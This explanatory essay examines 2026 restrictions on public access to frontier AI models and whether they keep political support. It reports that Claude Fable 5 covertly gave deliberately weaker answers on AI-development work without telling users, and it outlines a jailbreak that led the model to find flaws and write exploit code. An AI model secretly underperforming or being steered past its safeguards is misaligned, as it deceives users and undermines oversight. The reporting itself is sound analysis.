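# Can Safety Restrictions on Public Access to Powerful AI Models Keep Political Support?

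## How access to the strongest AI models came to be restricted

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. Until April 2026, companies usually sold these models to the public once testing was done. Since then, the strongest models have often gone first to governments and approved organizations, and some have never reached the general public. Meanwhile, towns across the United States have hosted the data centers that run AI. The worry is that people who live with the downsides of AI but cannot use the best models will stop supporting the restrictions.

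An access control is a rule or practice that limits who may use a model or which of its abilities they may use. Such controls work only on closed models, which stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company runs. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download and run its trained parameters (the numbers that determine its behavior), and cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

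### Why anyone would withhold a model

In 2026, the main reason for restricting access has been the risk of cyberattacks. Some software mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider crash a machine, steal data or take control. Finding one and writing an exploit, the code that takes advantage of it, used to require rare skill. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company's new model, Claude Mythos Preview, had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker remotely crash any machine running it. Another was in a line of video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching the flaw.

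Defenders need the same skill, because they have to find a flaw before they can fix it. The model is therefore a dual-use technology, meaning it has ordinary uses as well as dangerous ones, and the order in which people get access matters. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, 99 percent of the flaws still had no fix, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. A public release that day would have given attackers and defenders the tool at the same time, and attackers could have exploited flaws before organizations such as hospitals installed updates.

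The other danger developers name is biological misuse. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, described the fear that unrestricted access to this level of ability would make it easier to develop bioweapons. A head start probably helps less against that danger, because software makers can ship a patch in days, but nobody can protect a population from a new pathogen that quickly. Developers who take the biological risk seriously therefore have a reason to restrict access for much longer.

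Theft and copying threaten the developer as well as the public. Someone who steals a model's parameters can run it without its safeguards. A competitor without the parameters can still ask the model a great many questions and train a rival model on the answers, a technique called distillation. A developer can more easily catch someone doing this when it has few users and knows who they are.

Anthropic and OpenAI also have a financial interest in restricting access. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) pointed out that selective access lets them keep hacking abilities away from criminals and still charge for them, at a time when both companies were considering going public. DeepLearning.AI saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in the Mythos announcement and recalled OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, an early language model, in 2019. The suspicion is reasonable, but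 the bugs were real, since the maintainers of OpenBSD, the video software and the Linux kernel have patched the flaws that Anthropic described.

### Four kinds of restriction

Delay is the mildest restriction. In a staged release, a developer opens a model to larger groups over time, so people excluded at first only have to wait. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, traces the practice to the same GPT-2 episode, when OpenAI published versions of the model in phases to give people time to assess each one.

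A developer can also release a model to the public while keeping some of its abilities for vetted users. This is a form of tiered access, in which different groups get different models or abilities according to vetting, need or risk. The restriction can last indefinitely. A member of the public may use such a model every day and notice the restriction only when it blocks a request.

Governments have long used limits by nationality as a tool of foreign policy. An export control is a legal limit on supplying goods, software or knowledge to foreign countries or foreign nationals. US law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreign citizen in California as an export, which mattered a good deal in June.

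Government approval differs from the other three because it concerns who decides on access. A trusted partner is an organization that a developer or the US government has approved to use a model, or its riskier abilities, before the public can or when the public cannot. Until the summer of 2026, developers chose their trusted partners themselves.

One release can combine several of these restrictions, but they feel quite different to people without access. A person can wait out a delay or apply for a vetted tier, but someone excluded by nationality has no similar option. A firm that wants government approval has to know whom to ask and what the officials are looking for.

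### The first vetted lists

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7 together with Project Glasswing, a program for using the model in cyber defense. The program's eleven outside launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. It had no plans to open the model to everyone, but said it wanted users eventually to have models of the same class, once it had safeguards that could catch the most dangerous outputs.

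Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), dated June 2, added about 150 organizations to the initial list of about 50. That first group had by then found more than 10,000 severe flaws. Axios reported that other firms had spent the two months between the launch and the expansion lobbying for a place.

OpenAI's program, Trusted Access for Cyber, gave verified security workers fuller use of the publicly available GPT-5.5. People defending critical infrastructure got GPT-5.5-Cyber, a separate version with fewer guardrails. Like Anthropic, OpenAI vetted users and kept its least guarded model for a small group, but it started with a larger middle tier. The technology site Neowin overstated the contrast when it presented OpenAI's approach as the opposite of Anthropic's, with thousands of developers admitted rather than a few companies.

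### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on June 2, the day Glasswing expanded. Much of its text, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is about defending government computers, but Section 3 covers who sees a new model and when.

Section 3(a) creates the category of "covered frontier model." Officials are to develop classified tests of a model's cyber abilities and set the threshold above which a model counts as covered. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, makes the decision in consultation with other officials. Cyber ability is the only criterion in this clause, so a model that was very good at designing pathogens but poor at hacking would not be covered under it. Developers and researchers may see the assessments "as appropriate," but the public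 has no right to see them.

Section 3(b) calls for a voluntary framework with three parts:

- Developers can ask the government whether a model still under development counts as covered.
- They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property.
- They can work with the government to choose the trusted partners who will have early access.

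Under the order, the 30 days end when the model goes to "other trusted partners." The government therefore gets access first, the partners second, and the public at some later point, for which the order sets no deadline. Press reports often describe the 30 days instead as a period before public release, as O'Brien (2026) does in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*.

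The text says partners are to be chosen to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, but it sets no selection criteria, application procedure or appeal process. Under section 5(c), it creates no right that a court could enforce.

When critics complain of licensing, the White House can point to Section 3(c), under which nothing in the section authorizes a mandatory license, preclearance or permit for releasing a model. Under a less prominent clause, 2(c)(iii), the Department of Homeland Security is to help state and local authorities, local utilities, community banks and rural hospitals get cybersecurity tools, including covered models "where appropriate." If a town with a data center has an official route to the strongest models, it is most likely this clause.

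### Fable 5 and the nineteen-day shutdown

On June 9 Anthropic released one model under two names. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with heavy safeguards. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations for risky cybersecurity or biology. When they detect it, the request goes to an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic said that at least 95 percent of sessions never triggered the switch, Nolan reported. It also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, accepting that this would irritate some customers so that everyone could use the rest of the model.

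The arrangement lasted three days. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company had to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. It had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including American users.

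The cause was a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found a prompt that led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but O'Brien reported that Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford and former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's research and also found no risk that other public models didn't pose. According to Anthropic, the directive gave no details of the government's concern. On the evidence available to outsiders, the finding looks too minor to justify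 the response.

The two sides settled within three weeks. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time but also flags more harmless coding requests. On June 26 the government allowed a set of US organizations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted all the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned on July 1, nineteen days after the shutdown. For the five days between the two models' return, approved organizations could use Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, while Fable 5, the version meant for the public, stayed off. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce." Anthropic said that government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law, and that this had not been such a process. Governments abroad had seen how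 quickly they could lose access to an American model.

### Approval becomes routine

OpenAI followed on June 26, when it announced its strongest model in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) and said that, at the government's request, only a small group of trusted partners would have access at first. O'Brien reported that there were about 20 partners, and OpenAI did not name them. The company added that such a process should not become the "long-term default" and that it expected a broad release within weeks. The administration had given its approval by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026).

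The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, interprets the episode as a successful threat, because OpenAI could hardly treat a request as optional when the government had just taken a rival's product off the market. OpenAI's stated reason was that a short preview was the best path to a wide release. Both explanations could be true. Either way, officials decided in practice when a model could go on sale, despite a clause denying any power to license.

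In mid-July, CNBC reported in *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) that the administration had begun deciding which companies could use the newest models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. CNBC cited two unnamed people, and a White House official denied that the government approves private companies' releases. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*, took CNBC's report to mean that the government now had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's equivalent program.

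In early August, the White House said it had met its deadline for the framework that the order had called for and did not plan to publish it. The order makes the tests and the threshold classified but not the framework itself, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Outsiders know about the framework from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it applies only to closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, and defines neither phrase clearly. During the 30 days of government review, a developer is to keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access. Axios could not establish who would count as a trusted partner, or whether a foreign government could.

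Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, observed that the framework's exclusion of open models exempts the Chinese releases that worry Washington most. The framework could hardly have included them, since it depends on developers volunteering, but the gap is large.

CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, and Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) found the same in mid-October. By then, companies were competing for trusted-partner status without knowing how officials award it, according to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist*. The selection process had also drawn criticism from both the left and the right.

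Over the same period, the developers' own access tiers became more open and orderly. On October 6 Anthropic replaced its single level of vetted access with three, described in its *Cyber Verification Program*. Defense Access, for work such as analyzing malware, is open to individuals on a paid plan who can show a government photo ID, and Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Red Team Access, for authorized break-in testing, is only for organizations, with up to 75 users each. Specialized Access covers tests on systems such as power grids and flight software. It allows 25 users, and Anthropic reviews each applicant together with the US government. The Glasswing members moved into this top tier. All three tiers now include Mythos models, so independent researchers can apply for access that only about 50 organizations had in April, though with tighter limits on use.

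Google followed on October 28 with Gemini 4 Carbon, which it gave first to a subset of cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program, and said it was taking part in the government's voluntary testing (TrustList, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon*). Thirteen days later, Google opened the model to developers, businesses, scientists and consumers (Kavukcuoglu, 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*) and rolled it out worldwide (Moon, 2026, *Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is now widely available around the world*). It is hard to tell from outside how much of the delay was Google's choice.

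As of December 2026, the public usually gets a new frontier model after a delay, with some abilities held back. Vetted users can apply for access to most of those abilities. The government examines new models first, under rules it has not shown to the people they affect.

### What it would take for the controls to last

A restriction is politically sustainable if it can survive elections, lobbying and shifts in opinion while still doing its job. The restriction has to keep working because a rule can last for decades by no longer restricting anything.

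Repeal is the visible way a restriction can end. Executive orders are especially easy to repeal because a new president can revoke them with a signature. Trump promised to repeal President Biden's 2023 order on AI and did so. Order 14409 could be revoked the same way.

It is harder to judge whether growing exceptions weaken a restriction. Each addition to an access list may be sensible, and together they may still leave the restriction with no effect. But a longer list doesn't by itself show that this is happening. Glasswing grew from roughly 50 organizations to 200 and then became part of a program with an application form, and Anthropic had always meant to widen access as safeguards improved. A better test than the list's length is whether the vetting still keeps out the people it was meant to exclude.

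Enforcement can also lapse without any change to the rule, if officials stop checking or if companies stop submitting models and nobody objects. With a classified threshold and an unpublished framework, outsiders would have trouble telling lapsed enforcement from full compliance.

Voters and legislators can directly change only some of these controls, namely government approval and limits by nationality. Companies run the vetted tiers and can drop them for commercial reasons. Public anger would affect these companies mainly through their customers or new laws.

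### The four links

The worry about resentment is really a chain of four claims, and each could fail while the others hold.

First, people feel the burdens of AI locally. A host community is the people who live near a data center and share its effects on power, water, land and taxes. Those effects vary from place to place, and the taxes can benefit the community.

Next, people have to notice that they are shut out, but few follow model releases, and someone who asks Fable 5 for help with a spreadsheet will never be blocked by a classifier. The June shutdown was easier to notice because it took away a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

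People then have to combine their complaints about data centers and restricted models into a single grievance. Someone can be annoyed by a data center's noise and by a chatbot's refusals without ever connecting them. A resident would have to see the data center down the road, think of the bank or agency using a model that she may not use, and feel that the bargain was unfair. Psychologists call this feeling of being unfairly worse off than a comparison group relative deprivation. Whether people make the connection may depend on procedural fairness, which is whether they think officials decided openly, by consistent rules and after hearing those affected.

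Finally, the grievance has to weaken the controls on models. Angry people could instead demand a halt to data center construction, lower electricity bills or even stricter rules for AI companies. The Center for American Progress describes public distrust of AI as "increasingly manifesting as anger at data centers."

A chain of four steps like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If, for illustration, each step had a 70 percent chance of holding once the earlier ones did, all four would hold about 24 percent of the time. The controls could also erode without any resentment, if developers lobby against delays that cost them sales or a new administration loses interest. A repeal or a loophole would therefore confirm the worry only if residents, or the politicians who answer to them, were among the people who pushed for it.

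## The view that exclusion breeds resentment and undoes the controls

People who hold this view think access controls erode their own political support. When some people have a model that others are denied, those without it gradually stop believing that safety is the reason. Once enough of them think the rules protect the powerful, a politician can win votes by promising to scrap the rules.

### The case for the view

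Tanya Verma wrote of the "closing of the frontier" in an April 2026 essay, the month Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview. The phrase comes from the history of the American West. After the 1890 census, officials reported that they could no longer draw a line where settlement ended, and in 1893 the historian Frederick Jackson Turner argued that free land had kept American society open. In the comparison with AI, the strongest models are the open land, because until that April a student could usually buy the same model as a bank.

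Some users described the change as a loss. *Superintelligence, Sold Separately*, which Berjikly wrote a day after Fable 5's release, called AI tools "the great equalizer" and declared that era over. Yet Berjikly also thought Fable 5 was by almost every measure the most capable AI that anyone could buy. The user was better off in absolute terms than a week earlier, and the grievance was about what other people had.

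Money was part of it too. Gizmodo, in *Anthropic’s Mythos Safeguards Stoke Fears of a ‘Permanent Underclass’*, quoted a user on X who gave the underclass a start date of June 23, when Anthropic planned to move Fable 5 from flat subscriptions to pay-as-you-go pricing. Fable 5 cost twice as much as Opus 4.8, and one subscriber paying $200 a month reported using up about 2 percent of the allowance every minute. Gizmodo also described resentment of Project Glasswing, which some people saw as a preview of a future in which only very rich organizations get the best models. It judged that a shortage of computing power was probably at least as important as safety in Anthropic's decision to hold Mythos back. If so, lifting every safety control would leave much of this anger in place, because the model would still be expensive. (When June 23 came, nobody could use Fable 5 at any price, because the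 government had forced it offline.)

Axios made the most complete version of the argument in July, in *Haves, have-nots and know-nots*. It described a ladder from free users through paying users and "power users" to an insider class that tests models "the rest of the world can only read about." Early access to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had become a mark of status in AI circles. Axios connected this ladder to the public support the industry depends on, arguing that it needs "broad social permission" for more data centers, more automation at work and more AI in schools and government, while ordinary Americans have to "absorb the disruption to jobs, energy and information feeds."

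This step gives the people at the bottom some leverage, because they can vote against a rezoning even though they cannot make Anthropic release Mythos. But Axios offered no evidence that residents reason this way, and its argument would apply almost as well if every model were public, since investors and heavy users would still collect most of the gains.

Axios also compared AI with electricity. By 1930 nearly 90 percent of urban homes had power, but only roughly 10 percent of farms did, and federal loans under the New Deal eventually closed the gap. The comparison shows that a technological divide can become a political issue. But nobody had banned farmers from having electricity, and the remedy was to run wires to the farms. Farmers also knew what they were missing, whereas few people have seen Mythos at work.

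### When a gap becomes a grievance

The size of a gap is often a poor guide to how much anger it causes. Researchers who surveyed American soldiers during the Second World War found that men in the Military Police, where promotion was slow, were happier with the promotion system than men in the Air Corps, where it was fast. The usual explanation is that airmen saw many of their peers promoted and expected the same for themselves.

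The British sociologist W. G. Runciman built a theory on such findings in *Relative Deprivation and Social Justice* (1966). He defined people as relatively deprived of something when they lack it, see others as having it, want it, and think it feasible that they should have it. He added the last condition to exclude fantasies. People can also compare themselves with their own past, so losing something counts too.

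The American psychologist Faye Crosby gave a stricter list in 1976. On her account, people who lack something resent it only if they

- see that someone else has it,
- want it,
- feel entitled to it,
- think they could feasibly get it, and
- do not blame themselves for lacking it.

A working security researcher in April 2026 met nearly all of these conditions. Anthropic had published the names of its main Glasswing partners, so the researcher knew that Apple and JPMorganChase had Mythos Preview. The model was especially good at the researcher's trade. The researcher had done nothing wrong, and models had normally been sold openly, which is how people come to feel entitled to them.

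How feasible access seems depends on the type of restriction. A developer that promises wider access later gives people a reason to expect it, and Axios noted in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Anthropic kept its promise in less than three months. On Runciman's definition, a model that is about to come out can cause more resentment than one nobody expects. But that resentment should end when the model is released, so it is a poor basis for a lasting movement.

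Most of the conditions fail for someone who uses a chatbot to plan meals. Such a person has probably never heard of Glasswing and has no wish to find flaws in an operating system. Self-blame may also hinder resentment. Axios' *Behind the Curtain — America's next class war* (2026) placed the real divide between experienced AI users and newcomers, and a newcomer may conclude that they should have learned to use the tools.

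Crosby's later survey of workers in Newton, Massachusetts, shows how much inequality people will put up with. Women earned less than men in comparable jobs but were about as satisfied with their own jobs, even though they thought employers treated women in general unfairly. Runciman called a person's sense of doing badly egoistic deprivation, and the sense that one's whole group is doing badly fraternal deprivation. Researchers usually link political action to fraternal deprivation, so the view that exclusion undoes the controls depends on people seeing themselves as a class that AI companies have shut out, which is why the word "underclass" matters.

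In 2012 Heather Smith, Thomas Pettigrew and colleagues combined 210 studies of relative deprivation and found that it predicted people's behavior only weakly on average. The link was stronger when researchers had measured anger at unfairness as well as whether people thought they had less. A survey that asked only whether people lack access to the best AI would therefore be a poor guide to whether they will act on it.

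### Why people value a freedom more after losing it

Relative deprivation concerns comparisons with others, whereas the American psychologist Jack Brehm studied the effect of the restriction itself. In his theory of reactance, published in 1966, people who believe they are free to do something and then find that freedom threatened want to win it back, and the forbidden option becomes more attractive to them. The reaction is stronger when the freedom matters to them and when the threat seems likely to lead to others.

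Brehm and his colleagues tested this by having students rate four records. Some students expected to choose one to keep, while others expected the experimenters to choose for them. The experimenters then told some students that the record they had ranked third was unavailable. Those who had expected to choose now rated it higher, but ratings showed no comparable rise among those who had expected the experimenters to choose.

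Miami, Florida, banned phosphate detergents to protect the water. Michael Mazis, Robert Settle and Dennis Leslie reported in 1973 that shoppers there thought more highly of those detergents than shoppers in Tampa, who could still buy them, so the ban seems to have improved the product's reputation.

On this theory, Mythos Preview should have caused less reactance than its fame suggests, because the public never had access to it and so lost no freedom. Reactance should be stronger when people lose something they already had, as with the withdrawal of Fable 5 three days after its release, or when a limit breaks a habit, such as when a coding assistant stops helping with work it did last month. Users don't react to a hidden limit until someone discovers it.

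Reactance may not last, either. Camille Wortman and Brehm argued in 1975 that people who keep failing to regain control eventually stop trying. People excluded indefinitely could therefore become resigned, which would be bad for them but would not threaten the controls.

### The outcry over Fable 5's hidden limits

The clearest outbreak of anger came within hours of Fable 5's release. Users could see when the model handed a request to Opus 4.8, but a paragraph in Fable 5's 319-page system card, the developer's safety report on the model, revealed another limit that they would not see. Fable 5 would give deliberately weaker answers to requests for help with cutting-edge AI development, without notifying the user (Goldman 2026, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*).

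The limit covered work such as designing the systems that train large models or the chips that run them. According to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the methods used to limit this work included altering the user's prompt and steering the model's internal activity. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. It said it wanted to avoid speeding up the developers most willing to break its terms.

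Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, objected to losing "my access to the cutting edge models for my work," an example of the sense of entitlement in Crosby's list. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic still used its best model for AI research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, who had co-led Anthropic's effort to build an AI scientist, called the concentration of such abilities "net negative for humanity." Others minded the deception most. Elie Bakouch of the startup Prime Intellect described the practice as "lying to the user," according to *Anthropic Reverses Claude Restrictions After Research Community's Pushback* in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East.

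Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible within two days, but "the restriction stayed," according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 curbs target China* (2026). The critics included open-source advocates, who often complain about Anthropic, and safety researchers, who usually defend it.

This was a real and spontaneous grievance among a small number of heavy users. It is poor evidence of broad public feeling, because the limit affected so little traffic, and poor evidence that resentment undoes controls, because the control survived in a more honest form.

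The better evidence for the view comes from Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI policy, who wrote that the episode greatly strengthened the argument that "AI safety has been hype to justify monopolistic behavior by labs." If people who advise governments come to believe that, they will doubt the next restriction even when the danger is real. Anthropic lost credibility with them over a rule that affected almost nobody and had nothing to do with hackers or pathogens. Mixing commercial protection with public safety seems especially likely to discredit both.

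### The subscribers' lawsuit

On September 18 four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. They alleged that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development, which would make the subscriptions worth less. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that most of the alleged coordination took place on September 12, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging the industry to slow down together and the other companies' leaders responded favorably in public.

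The lawyers argue that subscribers are entitled to the progress that competition would have produced, and are owed damages for losing it. The proposed class covers paying subscribers across the country, and OpenAI alone has more than 50 million. But lawyers define a class, and its members need not know that the case exists. The views of four named plaintiffs and a law firm are almost no evidence of how the other millions feel.

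The complaint also fits the resentment story badly. It concerns the pace of development. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026), the plaintiffs object to companies agreeing to slow down together for safety, but not to a company doing so on its own or to asking Congress or the White House for regulation. Their lead attorney, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if private agreements between companies governed its safety. That is a demand for public control over AI, which someone who wanted stricter access rules could also support.

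The suit could still weaken some restrictions. If companies feared being sued for damages for coordinating on safety, they would have trouble agreeing on common rules for who may use a dangerous ability. Each company's own tier for vetted users would be at less legal risk, since the plaintiffs accept precautions that a company takes on its own.

### Right-to-compute laws

At first sight, "right to compute" laws look like the political movement this view predicts. Montana passed the country's first, which the governor signed on April 16, 2025, according to Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025). The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires government limits on the private ownership or lawful use of computational resources to be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest" if they infringe rights to property and free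 expression. These resources include hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning.

Montana passed its law a year before Anthropic withheld Mythos, so the law cannot be a response to that decision. It also would not have helped anyone in June 2026, because it binds only the state and its counties, cities and towns, and expressly leaves federal law alone. Anthropic's decision to limit its own model was not a government action, and the Commerce Department's directive was federal.

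The law's origins are no more promising. *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, from Pluribus News, traced the bill to the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana whose board includes the bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov. In August 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a nonprofit that drafts model bills for state lawmakers, adopted a version that closely follows Montana's, according to the James Madison Institute's *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America*. ALEC promoted it again in March 2026 in a toolkit of seven model policies, according to Broadband Breakfast's *American Legislative Exchange Council Releases State Artificial Intelligence Policy Toolkit* (2026). Americans for Prosperity's *AI Policy Reform Playbook* (2026) recommended the act as a way to attract "innovators, entrepreneurs, and investors."

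NetChoice (2026), a trade association of large internet businesses, testified for a similar bill when New Hampshire considered it in January 2026. Its letter is about compliance burdens and free expression, and contains no complaint about people being shut out of the best models.

Advocates have drafted the right-to-compute campaign well, but it has had mixed success. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* reports that lawmakers in Ohio and South Dakota took up similar bills and that an Idaho measure failed in committee. Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026) records that New Hampshire's bill went to interim study and did not become law. The state's House had already rejected a right-to-compute constitutional amendment by voice vote, according to LegiList's *CACR 6*. A popular cause would probably have done better, particularly in New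 Hampshire, where voters dislike government interference.

Montana's Right to Compute Act has given companies an argument against towns that restrict data centers. In October 2026 Missoula's city council amended its zoning code to restrict them (Volheim 2026, *Local Missoula AI company files lawsuit against the City of Missoula*). A local company, CubCloud AI, then sued, arguing that the city's ban violates the act (Fairbanks 2026, *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions*). The act does allow governments to prevent or stop nuisances from data centers, but local officials said it hampers the public's power to regulate unpopular projects (Vanderby 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*). Here the right to compute conflicts with the anger of a host community, while lawmakers in other states have turned away from data center incentives (Bernard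 2026, *Data Center Discontent Drives State Legislation Surge*).

The slogan could still reach a larger audience. If Congress passed a similar law that bound federal agencies, the government would have to show a court that an order like the June directive was necessary and narrowly drawn. The government might well lose, given the public evidence about the Amazon jailbreak. People angry about a withheld model would then have a legal idea they could use, whoever had written it.

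### Whether people miss what they have never used

The main objection to this view is that most people do not know what they lack. Axios reported that nearly half of American adults use AI chatbots, but mostly to look up basic information. It also reported that OpenAI has more than 900 million weekly users and more than 50 million paying subscribers, so roughly one in eighteen pays. Far fewer use coding agents, where the difference between frontier models is clearest. Axios concluded that the names of the models "mean nothing" to most Americans.

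Defenders of the view can reply that few political causes start with majority support. Elihu Katz and Paul Lazarsfeld argued in *Personal Influence* (1955) that ideas often reach attentive people first, who then pass them on to friends and colleagues. Developers could be those attentive people for AI. They write the software other people use, their relatives ask them which chatbot to buy, and some of them have large followings online. The Fable 5 outcry shows how quickly they can organize, and Ball's part in it shows that officials listen to some of them.

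That reply works best where persuading a small, expert audience is enough. A company that sells to developers has to listen to them, and Anthropic did so within two days. But a member of Congress needs some reason to think that voters care, and a machine-learning engineer's anger about weakened help with training infrastructure means little to a nurse or a retired teacher. Some of the 63 percent of Americans who already think AI is advancing too quickly, according to the Pew figure Axios cites, might even be pleased to hear that a company is holding such work back.

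The people who spread a grievance also change it to suit their own aims. The class-action lawyers turned worries about a slowdown into a claim about subscription value. The think tanks used a right to own computers to argue against zoning. The safety researchers who criticized Fable 5 wanted Anthropic to be open about its limits, and most of them did not object to keeping hacking tools from criminals. The complaint about an underclass is the most likely to spread, because it needs no technical knowledge and concerns jobs and money. It would become far more persuasive if workers began losing contracts or promotions to rivals with better models, since they would then want those models and know exactly who had them.

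## The view that the public wants the controls

Only 8 percent of American adults think AI is developing too slowly. People who think the public wants the controls cite figures like this against the argument that restrictions will cause resentment. They believe voters fear AI more than they envy people with access to the best models, so politicians risk little by backing restrictions and would struggle to win support by promising to lift them.

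Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, reported on a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization, in late September 2026. In the poll, 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast. About 8 in 10 considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, compared with about half for promoting innovation.

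Fear might lead the public to support the controls, because most people would not notice being excluded from Mythos, whereas a criminal with the same model could shut down their hospital. Vetting users also addresses the danger that worries people most. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), conducted in the same week, found that 52 percent of adults were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, against 33 percent for AI agents doing harm on their own.

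### What the pollsters asked

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, makes the fullest case for the view. The institute, an advocacy group that wants a more cautious approach to AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, the two days after Anthropic released Fable 5 and just before the government forced it offline.

In most of the policy questions, people chose between two briefly described approaches. One choice was between allowing companies to decide whether the government could test their most advanced models and requiring companies to "submit them for government safety review before releasing them to the public." Required review won by 65 percent to 22. The institute asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and support ranged from 59 to 78 percent. Republicans and Democrats were two points apart on a formal review before release.

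The respondents came from opt-in panels, which people choose to join, usually for small rewards. The institute weighted its sample to match the electorate by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody has measured, such as how much time panel members spend online, and the institute's 4.2-point margin of error does not account for them.

Polls that select people at random have similar results, though. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reports a survey of 1,320 adults conducted between June 16 and July 19. Sixty-eight percent thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8 percent thought it had done too much.

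Gallup had found a similar majority in a 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American technological leadership. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 80 percent wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible with fewer rules.

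The survey company Verasight began surveying 1,690 adults on June 18, six days into the Fable 5 shutdown. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports that 80 percent would let the federal government block the release of a system "found to pose a risk," and 89 percent wanted independent review of the most powerful systems before deployment. But 43 percent thought the rules that AI companies propose for themselves mainly benefit the companies, and only 9 percent thought they mainly protect the public.

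Verasight also asked whom people trusted more to judge whether the disputed model was safe. Thirty percent chose the government, 14 percent chose Anthropic, and 56 percent said they didn't know enough about it to have an opinion. Officials had just taken a popular product away from every American who used it, so conditions strongly favored a backlash. Among people with an opinion, the government still led by about two to one. But the question was about trust, and someone could trust the government's judgment and still think this shutdown was a mistake.

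### The people most likely to feel excluded

If restrictions cause resentment, it should appear first among people who use AI a lot. Annenberg's figures allow a rough check. Among people who had used AI many times or almost every day in the past month, 63 percent thought the government had done too little to regulate it and 6 percent thought it had done too much. Among those who had not used AI at all, 13 percent thought the government had done too much.

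Annenberg had asked the same question in February and March, and 93 percent of those respondents took part again in the summer. Between the two surveys, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview and the government forced Fable 5 offline. The share who thought the government regulated AI too much was 8 percent in both surveys. This is the best evidence available against the idea that the restrictions had already turned the public against regulation. It would be stronger if more people had heard of the restrictions, and some respondents may not have thought of a company's decision to withhold its own model as regulation.

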